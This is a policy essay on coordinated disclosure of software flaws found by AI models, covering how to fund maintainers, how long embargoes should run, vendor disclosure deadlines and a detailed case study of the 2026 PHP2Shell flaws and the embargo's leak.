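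The objection to charging providers is that they didn't create the flaws. A company that built its products on a free library needed those flaws fixed whether or not anyone had found them, and an attacker might have found them next. Charging providers could also lead them to scan less or report fewer of the flaws they find. A charge on providers' own reports wouldn't cover most of the extra work either. OpenSSL, whose encryption code protects much internet traffic, told Poireault that messages to its security inbox had risen from about nine a month to roughly 70. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, said in May that the kernel's private security list had become "almost entirely unmanageable" because different researchers were finding the same flaws with the same tools. Providers supply those tools but don't choose the targets or send the reports.

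The companies that use the software have the better reason to pay for its upkeep, because they benefit from it every day. But they have a poor record of doing so, largely because each gains just as much if another company pays. Even curl's pause in July didn't prompt any of them to buy a support contract. Some are now finding that leaving upkeep to others has limits. Chainguard's security chief, Quincy Castro, told Poireault that banks had approached Chainguard because they had used frontier models to find flaws and were not equipped to fix them. Coalitions are a sensible answer because they let competitors share a cost that none of them wants to pay alone.

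The fairest arrangement is for each organisation to pay the costs it controls. A provider that scans a project on its own initiative should pay for the time maintainers spend reviewing its reports. If it sends more reports than they can handle, it should also pay for an engineer to write and test patches. Companies that depend on the software should pay the costs that continue after the scan: permanent staff, backports and better tests. A bank that depends on the software and runs its own scans should pay for both.

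Funders should pay maintainers for their time, whatever the maintainers decide about a patch. A fee for each accepted fix would invite a flood of submissions, as curl's payments for reports did. A provider can also more safely give through a body such as Alpha-Omega than pay a project directly, because a maintainer whose salary comes from the provider may find it hard to reject its patches or dispute its deadlines.

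Even generous funding works slowly, because a newcomer needs time to learn the code and a volunteer with another job may not want more hours. Short grants make this worse. Dusch has six months and must spend part of that time planning how to continue the work after the grant ends.

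## Whom to tell before publication, when, and how much

If the image library's maintainers published their fix as soon as they had tested it, distributors and web hosts would not be ready for it. So maintainers usually warn some of these organisations first, under embargo. This gives those organisations time to prepare, but any of them could leak details of the flaw, and each day of waiting gives attackers another day to find it themselves.

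### The cost of one more organisation and one more day

Suppose each organisation has a 0.5% chance of leaking the secret, perhaps through a misdirected email or a careless change to public code, and that leaks are independent. If the maintainers tell *n* organisations, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.995ⁿ. The table also shows a more pessimistic rate of 2%. Both rates are illustrative.

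| Organisations told | Chance of a leak at 0.5% each | Chance of a leak at 2% each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 18% |
| 30 | 14% | 45% |
| 100 | 39% | 87% |

Real leaks are not independent. If 100 people read one mailing list, a single break-in at its server exposes the secret, however careful those people are.

The same reasoning gives a rough test for whether to tell one more organisation. Suppose attackers would compromise 3,000 servers even after a week's notice, but 20,000 if the news leaked. An organisation with a 0.5% chance of leaking then adds up to 85 servers (0.5% of the extra 17,000) to the expected total. That risk is well worth taking for a distributor whose packages reach 50,000 machines, but not for a firm with 40 servers, because telling the firm would save at most 40.

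The risk of discovery grows with time in a similar way. If attackers have a daily chance *r* of finding the flaw, their chance of finding it within *d* days is 1 − (1 − *r*)ᵈ. The next table also uses invented figures. In it, the fix is finished and the maintainers choose how much notice to give. With more notice, fewer servers are compromised after a planned release, but if attackers find the flaw during the embargo, they compromise 20,000. The last three columns average the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

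| Days of notice | Servers lost after a planned release | Expected loss at 0.1% a day | Expected loss at 0.5% a day | Expected loss at 1% a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 6,000 | 6,000 | 6,200 | 6,400 |
| 7 | 3,000 | 3,100 | 3,600 | 4,200 |
| 14 | 2,000 | 2,300 | 3,200 | 4,400 |
| 30 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 4,100 | 6,300 |

Of these options, an embargo of 30 days is best at the lowest rate, 14 days at the middle rate and seven at the highest. An extra day of embargo helps only if it saves more servers through preparation than it loses through added risk. The first week is worthwhile at all three rates because most of the preparation happens then. Immediate publication would be better than even three days' notice only if the daily chance were above about 10%.

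### How often someone else finds the same flaw

The older estimates of rediscovery were low. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND study of a private stockpile of secret flaws, estimated that outsiders found about 5.7% of them in a year. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) used bug records for browsers and other popular software, and estimated that at least two parties found 15 to 20% of flaws within a year. Spread evenly over the year, these figures imply a roughly 1 to 5% chance of rediscovery during a 90-day embargo, and the second finder would often be another honest researcher.

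In 2026, however, maintainers saw several parties find the same flaw while it was still under embargo, according to *LLM-driven security reports disrupt coordinated disclosure*, an article on the Linux news site LWN. Anthropic also reports a rising rate of rediscovery but gives no number. According to OpenAI, the security firm Calif used an OpenAI model to find a critical flaw in PHP, and the cloud security company Wiz independently found the same flaw and a second one.

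Searching for flaws has also become cheap. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published in November, describes a single automated run that confirmed 948 flaws in the Linux kernel and drafted patches for them. Each flaw would let someone with an ordinary account take over the machine. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw. In July the security company Searchlight Cyber found a flaw that let strangers run commands on WordPress sites. The flaw affected hundreds of millions of websites, and finding it took about ten hours and $25 of computing.

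Not everyone accepts that duplicates are common. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a thread on the oss-security list, ROI AI (2026) said it had reported about a dozen flaws to one major project and had not been told that any was a duplicate. Bachmeyer (2026) replied that most maintainers had probably stopped answering invalid AI-written reports. He gave more weight to the account of someone who enters such reports into a bug tracker. ROI AI was writing from a sales address, and a dozen reports are weak evidence in any case.

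A project can use its own records to estimate how often other people find a flaw it is keeping secret. If it kept 40 flaws secret for an average of 20 days and received four duplicate reports, the rate is four in 800 flaw-days, or 0.5% a day for each flaw. This rate leaves out attackers, who don't report what they find, so the project still has to guess how many of them are looking.

A rough description of an unpublished flaw may be enough for attackers to find it. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge professor who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, who had heard roughly what one such flaw was about. He said that was enough for his own AI agents to find the exploit, and that he could have been using it well before the public patch. The developer Simon Willison commented that open-source embargoes appeared incompatible with discovery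 this fast.

This is one person's experience, and an expert maintainer probably directs a search better than most criminals would. Still, it broadens what counts as a leak. An employee who would never forward the maintainers' email might tell a friend that an image library will keep them busy on Tuesday. If that remark is enough for an attacker to find the flaw, the 2% column in the first table is more realistic than the 0.5% one.

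### OpenAI's five-stage plan

On 21 October 2026 OpenAI published a plan for handling critical flaws that affect many products at once. It grew out of two months of work on the PHP flaws, during which OpenAI led a group of maintainers, researchers and security companies. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes the plan's five stages.

| Stage | Who takes part | What they do |
|---|---|---|
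| 1. Confirm and fix | Maintainers, researchers and technical partners | Confirm the flaw, assess its impact, then write and test a fix; use frontier models to look for ways around the fix and for variants |
| 2. Give a head start | Some affected organisations | A distributor adapts the fix to an older release, a web host tests a temporary defence, or a security vendor writes rules that block the attack |
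| 3. Bring in governments | National authorities | For PHP, these included the White House's Super Intelligence Force and Office of the National Cyber Director, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and international partners |
| 4. Widen the circle | More distributors, service providers and operators | Prepare, once the fix and the publication plan are settled |
| 5. Help after release | Everyone | Responders publish guidance and keep helping while operators install the patch |

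The order makes sense if the risk of a leak grows with time, because a large group told late can then be a smaller risk than a small group told early. Ten organisations that know a secret for 60 days hold it for a total of 600 organisation-days, while 100 that learn of it two days before release hold it for 200.

According to Zorz, whether an organisation is told early depends on whom it protects, how much time it needs to prepare, and whether it can keep a secret. OpenAI intends to apply the same criteria to comparable organisations, but the maintainers make the final decision. A Linux distribution that supports old versions of the image library would probably be told at stage two, since backporting takes days. A large web host that can switch on a prepared defence in an hour could wait until stage four. A hospital that installs whatever its supplier sends has nothing to do before the release,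 so it would have to keep an early warning secret without being able to act on it.

Deciding what to tell authorities is harder. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that financial regulators pressed Anthropic for findings that its Glasswing partners had made under confidentiality agreements. Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens* quotes a statement from an Anthropic spokeswoman that the partners had asked for the agreements themselves. Anthropic later loosened them so that partners could share important information more widely. A regulator cannot repair a software library, but it can tell banks to have staff on duty on a certain night. To do that, it needs the date and the affected product but no technical details. Some governments also break into other countries' computers, so maintainers have reason to be careful about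 sending them a working exploit.

Under OpenAI's plan, participants get only as much detail as their job requires, ranging from network logs that show the traces an attack leaves to a working proof-of-concept exploit. For the image library, a bank's monitoring team could manage with the traces. A firewall vendor would need to know what distinguishes a malicious picture from a harmless one, and a distributor would need the patch. Only those who test the fix and the defences would need the picture that takes over a server. These limits reduce the damage from a leak but don't eliminate it. OpenAI acknowledges that "even limited details can reveal a vulnerability", and Madhavapeddy found the same. A firewall rule may reveal the attack to anyone who can read it, so shipping the rule to customers early can end the secrecy.

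The maintainers and their partners would reconsider the date if any of these things happened:

- attackers began using the flaw
- the secret leaked
- a public patch gave the flaw away
- work on the fix stalled for so long that the delay itself endangered users.

An independent second report also belongs on this list. Wiz's discovery of the PHP flaws showed that others could find them, which was a reason to hurry. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that the PHP Foundation had to publish earlier than it had planned.

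OpenAI asked maintainers, researchers and operators how long embargoes should last, and the plan gives no number of days. It also asked how to weigh early notice against the risk of leaks, and how to fix old packages that no longer get security updates. Another question was whether governments or operators should use a vulnerability to patch machines that they own or are authorised to manage but can no longer log in to. In the long run, OpenAI imagines constant scanning of the whole internet, with vulnerabilities either reported to a website's owner or patched directly on the site.

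The plan's main weakness is how much work it takes. A two-month effort by several companies and governments is reasonable for PHP, but OpenAI already knew of several other significant flaws and expected many more within months. It cannot assemble such a group for each one, so for most flaws it has to rely on a published deadline instead.

### Deadlines at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI

Anthropic and Google both shortened their disclosure deadlines in November 2026, three days apart. OpenAI does not set a deadline. The table compares Anthropic's policy with Google Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* and OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025).

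| | Anthropic, for reports from 1 January 2027 | Google's Project Zero | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline | 30 days for high and critical severity, 45 for the rest | 90 days; 60 from 2 February 2027; 30 from 3 January 2028 | None |
| Extra time | 14 days on request if a fix is under way; longer for unusually difficult repairs | Rare exceptions, five in 12 years | Case by case |
| If attackers already use the flaw | 7 days, or 14 if the maintainer is working on a fix | 7 days | May publish |
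| If nobody replies | Aims to contact an outside coordinator after 15 days; publishes at the deadline | Publishes at the deadline | May tell authorities or the public |
| Full details after a patch | Usually 30 days later | On the original deadline, whenever the patch came out | Usually with the maintainer's consent |

Until November, Project Zero waited 30 days after each patch before explaining the flaw, so that users had time to install the patch. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) attributes the change to how quickly attackers can now turn a patch into an exploit, and considers zero a reasonable estimate of the time they need. Holding back the explanation therefore protects few people and may persuade users that they can wait to install the patch. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) reports that an attacker had a working exploit nine hours after a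 critical flaw was disclosed. In the WordPress case, demonstrations were circulating within hours of the patch and attacks began in less than two days.

The new rule gives vendors a reason to patch quickly, because their users then have longer to install the patch before Project Zero publishes the details on day 90. Users have 43 days if the vendor releases a patch on day 47, compared with 30 under the old rule, but none if the vendor takes the full 90 days.

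Anthropic still waits after a patch is released before publishing full technical details, but it cut the wait from 45 days to 30. Silvanovich's evidence is a good argument against relying on that wait, though the delay may still slow less skilled attackers. In June VulnCheck complained that Anthropic's policy seemed contradictory. In the current version, Anthropic still promises both to share details once a patch is out and to withhold full technical details for a month. It can do both if the earlier notice leaves out the method of attack, but Anthropic could make that clearer.

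The companies also disagree about whether a flaw's severity should affect the deadline. Silvanovich argues that it should not, because attackers are no less likely to find a minor flaw than a serious one. That is true, but they could do less harm with a minor flaw, so it is reasonable to give maintainers longer to fix it. This is difficult in practice because people disagree about severity ratings. Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's rating, so a maintainer who wants 15 more days has a reason to choose "medium".

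Project Zero is shortening its deadline in steps because vendors warned that an abrupt change would make flaws public before they could fix them. They also thought they might rush to fix Project Zero's reports ahead of more serious ones from others, or that some vendors would decide they could never meet the deadline and stop trying. All three concerns apply even more to volunteers. Yet Anthropic, which reports mainly to open-source projects, will reach 30 days for serious flaws a year before Project Zero does. Its extensions, suggested patches and agreed pace of reporting will help, and the new deadlines do not apply to AI findings that no person has reviewed. But a project with hundreds of hours of repairs waiting may not be able to fix a flaw within 30 days, before attackers get the details.

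Anthropic has not always enforced its own deadlines. In June, VulnCheck counted ten findings that had passed the 90-day limit without publication. In November, Anthropic acknowledged that some high- and critical-severity flaws were overdue and gave their maintainers another 30 days. The delay may well have protected users, but maintainers who see deadlines pass without consequences have less reason to meet the next one. It would be better to grant extensions openly, with a new date for each.

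OpenAI avoids this problem by not promising a publication date, which can suit a volunteer who needs four months. This is harder on everyone else, because operators can't plan when publication depends on whether OpenAI thinks a maintainer has been diligent enough. OpenAI also checks whether it uses the affected software and, if it does, alerts its own teams. That is sensible, but it gives the finder a head start without requiring it to pass any of the three tests.

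Even announcing that a flaw exists can help attackers. Soon after reporting a flaw, Project Zero publishes the vendor, the product and the date. This reveals little for a product as large as Windows, but for a small library it might be enough for an AI agent to find the flaw. Anthropic is more cautious in its public ledger, which shows only the hash and its date until the maintainers have the report. Anthropic then adds the severity, but withholds the project's name and the type of flaw until the disclosure period ends.

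### The case for ending embargoes

Some maintainers doubt that secrecy is still worth the trouble. In April 2026 Jeremy Stanley, the advisory publisher mentioned earlier, told the oss-security list that he was "sorely tempted" to assume that others could easily find any flaw discovered with a language model, and to stop handling such flaws under embargo. Alan Coopersmith, an engineer at Oracle, replied that maintainers of the Linux kernel and of three DNS servers (programs that look up internet addresses) seemed to agree.

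Bachmeyer argued that secrecy can itself delay the patch. A team under embargo may be unable to use its public test systems or consult the person who wrote the code ten years ago. The embargo also protects users only until somebody else finds the flaw with the same tool. That person may send the maintainers a duplicate report, or may be a criminal who exploits the flaw while the maintainers are still keeping it quiet. He suggested that duplicate reports might mark a flaw as "quasi-public" and be a signal to drop the embargo and fix it faster.

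ROI AI disagreed in the thread, arguing that private reports let a project work to its own timetable, while publication adds pressure and helps attackers. Bachmeyer suspected that its replies were machine-generated and meant to sell something, but the argument is reasonable either way. Silvanovich partly agrees. She thinks delaying publication still has short-term benefits, though they are declining.

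The time saved by working in the open therefore matters. Suppose a project needs 21 days to fix a flaw in private but only seven in public, where anyone can help. Attackers would know about the public flaw for nearly all of those seven days, but about the private one only if they found it themselves. If the chance of that were 1% a day, they would know about it for an average of about two days before the patch. At 4% a day, the two approaches give attackers about the same amount of time, and above that the public fix gives them less. These averages don't account for the number of attackers, which may be a single group if the flaw is secret but could be anyone if it is public. However, operators who know about a flaw can protect themselves before the patch, for example by blocking picture uploads or disconnecting a server.

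Supporters of embargoes can reply that attackers may not yet have found a flaw, even if they could. OpenAI spent $1.2 million searching the Linux kernel, and an attacker with the same model would also have to choose the right program and pay to search it. Once the flaw is published, every attacker can learn about it on the same day for free.

The best argument for immediate publication is that a single attacker can do harm, and that flaws found by AI are not typical. The average rediscovery rate includes obscure flaws that nobody will look for again. Flaws that a widely available model finds on its first attempt may be rediscovered far more often, perhaps often enough to justify publishing immediately.

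According to LWN, the way a flaw called Copy Fail was disclosed left vendors, projects and users scrambling. A distributor surprised in this way can start adapting and testing the fix only when attackers already have the description. If the packages take two days and an exploit takes nine hours, even the most careful customers are exposed for 39 hours. With notice, the packages could have come out with the advisory. Opponents of embargoes can fairly answer that distributors who followed an open repair from the first day would not have been surprised, though they would have been racing attackers from that day on.

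Coordinated disclosure still seems worth keeping for flaws that let strangers take over widely used servers, though LWN's article suggests the practice may disappear. A few days' notice to the main distributors prevents a lot of harm, even when rediscovery rates are high. For minor flaws, maintainers' time matters more than secrecy, and curl's decision to handle low- and medium-severity reports in public is sensible for an overloaded project.

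A duplicate report should shorten the embargo. If ten days remain and the packages need two more days of testing, the maintainers should publish in two days. If word of the vulnerability is already spreading, even two days may be too long. Maintainers can prepare for this when they first contact distributors, by agreeing on who may order an early release and keeping a version of the patch that everyone could ship within hours.

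## The PHP emergency of 2026 step by step

On 21 October 2026 the PHP project released fixes for two critical flaws, together nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger take over a web server without a password. PHP runs about 70% of the websites whose server-side language is known. An AI-assisted audit had shown in August how dangerous the flaws were. Companies and governments then prepared in secret until word got out the day before the release.

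The PHP Foundation (2026), in *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security*, traced both flaws to how PHP handles a request it has to abandon partway through. In the first, PHP runs out of memory while preparing internal data and later uses that data as if it were complete. In the second, an error leaves PHP referring to memory that belonged to an earlier request. Nearly every request passes through the affected code, so the flaws were serious and a careless fix could have disrupted a large part of the web. EconoTimes' *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak* (2026) gives both a severity of 9.2 out of 10.

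### 2024: a warning without a deadline

PHP's developers already knew about the first flaw. In 2024 the security firm Quarkslab spent two months on the audit that the Sovereign Tech Agency paid for. According to the PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025), the auditors wrote a threat model, reviewed code by hand, tested the running program and checked the cryptography, but a tight budget limited them to the most critical parts. A developer working for the Foundation noticed signs of the out-of-memory flaw while fixing a problem the auditors had reported.

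At that point a few people on PHP's security team knew that memory could become corrupted. They suspected an attacker might exploit this, but nobody had found a way. They could accept an imperfect fix, keep looking for a better one, or put the problem aside for more urgent work.

The team developed several fixes but could not choose between them. Some would have broken existing programs or given attackers a new way to crash servers. Others needed changes to many extensions, which are add-ons that other people maintain. The team made decisions by consensus, its members feared shipping the wrong fix, and the few developers who understood this part of PHP had many other duties. Work stopped and restarted for months. The Foundation calls the delay "a structural failure" and blames both the decision process and a lack of resources.

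Greig wrote that officials took no action in 2024, but the Foundation says the team kept trying and could not agree. Users were exposed either way. If the Foundation is right, the team needs a way to reach decisions more than it needs another warning.

The team also faced no outside pressure. PHP's own developer had found the flaw, so no outside researcher had set a date for publishing it. The audit didn't reveal unfixed problems to outsiders either, because the Quarkslab auditors, Loayza Meneses, Bossuat and colleagues (2025), withheld the details of security issues from their report until fixes were in place. Withholding them was sensible, but it left the pace of repair entirely to the team.

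### August: proof that the flaw was dangerous

Earlier in 2026 the Foundation worked with Alpha-Omega to scan PHP with Anthropic's Claude Mythos, but it credits later reports with revealing the full danger. On 30 July Calif began an audit of PHP under Patch the Planet, and on 11 August a Calif researcher reported that the out-of-memory flaw allowed a complete takeover. OpenAI says Calif found the flaw with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. According to Greig, Calif also credited another researcher with first discovering the flaw and writing an exploit.

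The AI-assisted work therefore showed that a known weakness was exploitable, which two years of intermittent work had not done. *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026) quotes researchers at Wiz as saying that this took "an exceptionally complex chain of steps". That difficulty had probably protected PHP's users, but it had also made fixing the flaw easy to postpone.

OpenAI independently reported the same cause on the same day as Calif. Wiz followed on 24 August with another way to attack it, and OpenAI sent more on 18 September. OpenAI and Calif were presumably using similar models, so their agreement is weak evidence of what other people could find. The Wiz report is better evidence, so within two weeks PHP's maintainers had good reason to think that a capable attacker could find the flaw too.

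They kept the flaw secret and made a proper repair their top priority rather than rush out a partial fix. Several people at the Foundation worked on it full time, eventually through weekends and around the clock, which the Foundation says would have been impossible without its funding. Two of its security staff were new. Daubois had joined in July, and Daniel Scherzer arrived in September to make PHP harder to attack.

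The maintainers eventually planned the release for 22 October, 72 days after Calif's report of 11 August. A normal 90-day deadline would have expired on 9 November. Under the rules Anthropic will apply from January, the report would have become public on 10 September, or on 24 September with the standard extension, so PHP would have needed the extra time that Anthropic can allow for unusually difficult repairs.

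### Preparing about 100 vendors

The maintainers led the work on the fixes while OpenAI coordinated the wider group. This arrangement became the model for OpenAI's five-stage plan. Cloudflare and Wiz helped prepare defences for use at release. Distributors received the patch in advance so they could package it. US agencies and international partners also knew that something serious was coming.

*Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) reports that Nils Adermann, a board member of the PHP Foundation, later put the number of vendors working to the embargo at close to 100. At the illustrative rates used earlier, a secret shared with that many vendors has a 39% to 87% chance of leaking. The maintainers could reasonably accept that risk because PHP reaches users through so many distributors and web hosts, but they needed to be ready for a leak.

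Chainguard, which supplies container images, joined late. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, says one of the original researchers told the company on Friday 16 October that something was coming in PHP. That night Chainguard itself found the flaw by giving a frontier model a basic prompt to look for bad vulnerabilities in PHP. It received the full details on Saturday, confirmed that some of its findings matched the original report, and helped test the fixes.

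Chainguard knew which program to search and that there was something to find, so this was not quite independent rediscovery. It is still alarming, because Madhavapeddy had needed only a rough description to find a flaw in OCaml, and Chainguard apparently needed little more than the name of the software. By then, anyone who heard that PHP was about to fix something serious might have been able to find the flaw.

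On the same Saturday, someone tried to exploit the flaws on an Amazon honeypot, a decoy server set up to attract attackers and record what they do. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the traffic came through a commercial anonymity network. Amazon thought a malicious actor was probably responsible but did not know how that actor had obtained information about the flaws.

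Amazon made the attempt public only after the patches were out, and it isn't clear whether the embargo group knew about it sooner. If the maintainers had known on Saturday, they would have had a strong reason to release the fixes as soon as enough distributors were ready. Releasing them immediately would also have been risky, because they were still being tested.

### Tuesday 20 October: the secret gets out

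At about 15:00 UTC on Tuesday, the two CVE numbers began to circulate online. A user of the forum Hacker News had written that a "reliable source" expected an announcement on Thursday about two PHP flaws, each with the maximum severity of 10. The post was right in its essentials but slightly wrong about the severity and the time. The security firm watchTowr then confirmed that the flaws were real, according to Threat Landscape's *PHP Core RCEs CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619 Leak Early* (2026).

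Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* reports that the user had not known about any restrictions. If so, the failure happened earlier, when someone passed the news to a person who had never agreed to keep it secret. watchTowr's confirmation gave operators a reason to prepare, but it also gave attackers a reason to search PHP's code.

Calif then mistakenly published a video of its exploit working against several targets. The company deleted the video, but copies spread. The Foundation says the video revealed more about the flaws and sped up other people's attempts to write exploits. Its staff saw several of these attempts circulate on Tuesday evening but found none that worked.

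The maintainers had three options:

- keep to Thursday, giving distributors all the time they had expected
- publish immediately, although some distributors had not finished their packages
- choose an earlier time that most distributors could meet.

They moved the release to 14:00 UTC on Wednesday, which cut the time between the leak and the patch from 48 hours to 23. This looks like the right decision. Keeping the original date would have given everyone who had heard the rumour another day to search the code. Publishing at once would have shown attackers exactly what had changed while the many users who get their packages from distributors still had nothing to install.

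### Wednesday 21 October: two releases

Amazon's decoy servers recorded new exploit attempts starting at about 02:00 UTC. The attempts came from several sources and differed enough for Amazon to suspect more than one attacker.

Chainguard published container images with the fix at 07:41 UTC, six hours and 19 minutes before the agreed time. The PHP project released versions 8.5.12, 8.4.27, 8.3.36 and 8.2.35 that afternoon. There were no official releases for versions older than 8.2, which many servers still run. The security team also prepared minimal source code patches for versions 7.4, 8.0 and 8.1 for people who could build PHP themselves.

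Government officials from the United States to Japan told companies to install the patch or consider taking their sites down. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and its partners asked organisations to find their PHP applications and start with those facing the internet. American officials had known about the flaws beforehand, which probably helped CISA publish its alert the same day.

Many organisations took websites offline without waiting for the patch. Greig reported that companies and governments took down hundreds of sites. According to Poireault, these included sites belonging to French public bodies, the University of Vienna and the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre. Some Wikipedia services and the forum 4chan also went down. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators spending the day working out whether they ran PHP,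 where to get the right package and how to tell whether it had installed.

Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, called the process a model in some ways but thought it "broke down" at the critical moment. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, judged that the embargo had largely held. Both descriptions are fair, because the public heard nothing for ten weeks after Calif's report, but the plan then failed in its last two days. The maintainers wrote the fix during those ten weeks, so a leak in August would have been far worse.

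### Was Chainguard right to release early?

Lorenc published his reasons after the release, and Adermann replied. In a statement written by Adermann, the PHP Foundation had accused Chainguard of disregarding "weeks of work by many parties". Barnes, who runs a news site for PHP developers, reported both positions and sided with the Foundation.

| Question | Dan Lorenc, Chainguard | Nils Adermann and the PHP Foundation |
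|---|---|---|
| Were attackers already using the flaws? | Several vendors had confirmed exploits in the wild by Tuesday night | People were probing and trying to exploit the flaws; nobody had confirmed a working exploit |
| How secret were the flaws by then? | Chainguard had found them easily, and much about the fixes was already public | The group had reviewed the embargo repeatedly as new information arrived |
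| Did Chainguard consult anyone? | Lorenc spoke to several researchers, decided, then notified the group immediately | Chainguard acted alone, without any communication with the PHP team |
| Who gained or lost? | Anyone could use the fixed images, not just customers | Attackers could study the fix while other users waited for it |

The first disagreement is partly about the phrase "exploited in the wild", which can mean that attackers are sending exploits to real systems or that those exploits are succeeding. Amazon's record of 17 October shows that Lorenc was right in the first sense, even if nobody in the group had seen that record on Tuesday. Amazon did not know whether the attempt would have worked on a real server, so its record doesn't contradict Adermann in the second sense.

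Cloudflare's figures support the same reading. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, reported thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the official release. Chainguard published its images about a third of the way through that period, so they could have encouraged some of the attempts. They cannot explain the earlier attempts that Amazon saw, which began almost six hours before Chainguard published anything.

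Lorenc's best argument is how easily his company found the flaw. If a vague hint and one night were enough for Chainguard, Tuesday's rumour gave everyone the same opportunity, and attackers who succeeded would not announce it. Waiting for proof of a break-in would also mean waiting until someone had been harmed. Lorenc says the disclosure guidelines allow early release once there is evidence of exploitation, and that sort of rule is sensible.

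Barnes replies that if probing can end an embargo, no embargo is possible, because someone is always probing. That is true of ordinary scanning, but an attempt aimed at a flaw that only a small group should know about is more serious, because it suggests that others have learned of it. After Tuesday's leak, though, even such attempts were ambiguous, since outsiders could have been testing guesses based on the rumour and the video.

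The case against Chainguard's timing is stronger. The images contained the repaired program, so attackers could compare it with the old one. If an attacker needed nine hours to turn that comparison into a working exploit, as in the case reported by Axios, they would finish at 16:41 UTC starting from Chainguard's images, or at 23:00 starting from the official release. Any server patched between those times would be exposed for a while only if the attacker had started from Chainguard's images.

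Only people who used Chainguard's images, or could switch to them at short notice, could install the fix six hours earlier. Everyone else faced more risk and could do nothing about it. There is no public evidence that anyone learned how to attack PHP from the images, so the early release may have done no damage. The precedent is more worrying, because a distributor that expects one of the other 99 to release early has a reason to go first.

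Although Lorenc had good reason to argue for an earlier release, he had little justification for making one on his own. The accounts still conflict over whom he told. "The group" might have been other researchers in a shared channel, while "the PHP team" meant the maintainers. Neither man has said exactly who received the message or when.

The group would have avoided much of this if it had agreed in writing beforehand whether attempts were enough to end the embargo, or only working exploits, and who would decide. Lorenc says Chainguard has been handling hundreds of disclosures a day for three months, so people will face the same choice again with less time to discuss it.

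### What attackers achieved

Attacks rose sharply after the release. Riley (2026), in *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says*, reports that Cloudflare saw tens of thousands of attempts in the first 45 minutes, hundreds of thousands within two hours, and millions by late Wednesday. By the next day, the Wordfence firewall had blocked more than 74,000 attempts and probes against WordPress sites. Its makers had confirmed no break-ins among the more than five million sites they protect. Because the firewall was screening those sites for the attack, the lack of confirmed break-ins is better evidence that the defence worked than that unprotected sites were safe.

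SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that by 26 October a research laboratory in Delft had recorded more than 50,000 exploitation requests from over 600 addresses in 70 countries. Of those addresses, 171 had gone beyond probing and were sending code for the server to run. The busiest hour so far was that morning, so attackers had not lost interest.

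Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity supplied the first clear proof that attacks had succeeded. Attackers had used a working exploit to gain control of his decoy servers 35 times. Karimi had deliberately set up the servers to favour the attackers, and he cautioned that the results did not show the exploit would work reliably elsewhere.

| Evidence | When | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt against Amazon's decoy server | 17 October | Someone outside the embargo group probably knew of the flaws; the attempt might not have worked |
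| Thousands of attempts seen by Cloudflare | 21 October, before the release | Several people were trying, with unknown results |
| 35 takeovers of Karimi's decoy servers | By 26 October | Attackers had an exploit that worked in favourable conditions |
| Private exploit written by Trail of Bits | By 26 October | Its chief executive says it works against ordinary settings on several common set-ups; it has not been released |
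| Reported breach of a network linked to the US government | 28 October | If correct, attackers had reached real victims within a week of the patch |

The last entry is *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026), which reported that China-linked hackers had compromised 24 firewalls after attacking targets in four countries. This report deserves some caution. Palo Alto Networks had already said that an attack on a European government agency involved PHP2Shell, but withdrew the claim two days later because it could not confirm how the attackers got in. Whittaker's review of 30 October does not mention the US breach. Even if Corvin's report is right, 24 firewalls are very few compared with the number of servers that run PHP.

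Some break-ins from the early period may also have gone unnoticed. Amazon advised operators to look for signs of attack going back to at least 17 October. An operator who checked only from the day of the release would miss four days in which at least one attacker was active.

### November: the fix was incomplete

Within a month, operators who had worked through the night in October had to install another emergency PHP update. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reported on 19 November that the PHP project had fixed seven critical flaws that could let attackers run code on a server. One of them existed because the PHP2Shell fix was incomplete.

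The repair was incomplete despite ten weeks of work by people with access to some of the best models available. OpenAI's plan includes using such models to look for ways around a fix, but that search evidently missed at least one. The security team's old fear of choosing the wrong repair was reasonable. Yet a partial repair that needed correcting after four weeks was far better than two years without one, because the October release blocked the known attacks and the team could improve it afterwards.

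The seven flaws also make the October release look less exceptional. After finding one serious fault in how PHP handles memory and errors, researchers had good reason to examine the surrounding code.

### December: was the alarm excessive?

By early December, commentators were arguing about whether the response had been excessive. Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether "Black October" had been a real emergency or an overreaction to AI-discovered flaws.

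Sceptics can point out that many people had expected a wave of hacked websites, and none had come by late October. The flaws were hard to exploit reliably, which limited the danger even on unpatched servers. Meanwhile, organisations had closed public services and assigned staff to an emergency update, sometimes for sites that may never have been at serious risk.

The absence of mass attacks is only weak evidence that the warnings were unnecessary, because the warnings made people patch. Large hosts had fixes or defences ready on the first day, so attackers with a new exploit would have found fewer easy targets. Whittaker thought secrecy had probably prevented a number of break-ins, but also that the internet had been lucky. The exploit Trail of Bits kept private suggests that this luck depended partly on who finished a reliable exploit first.

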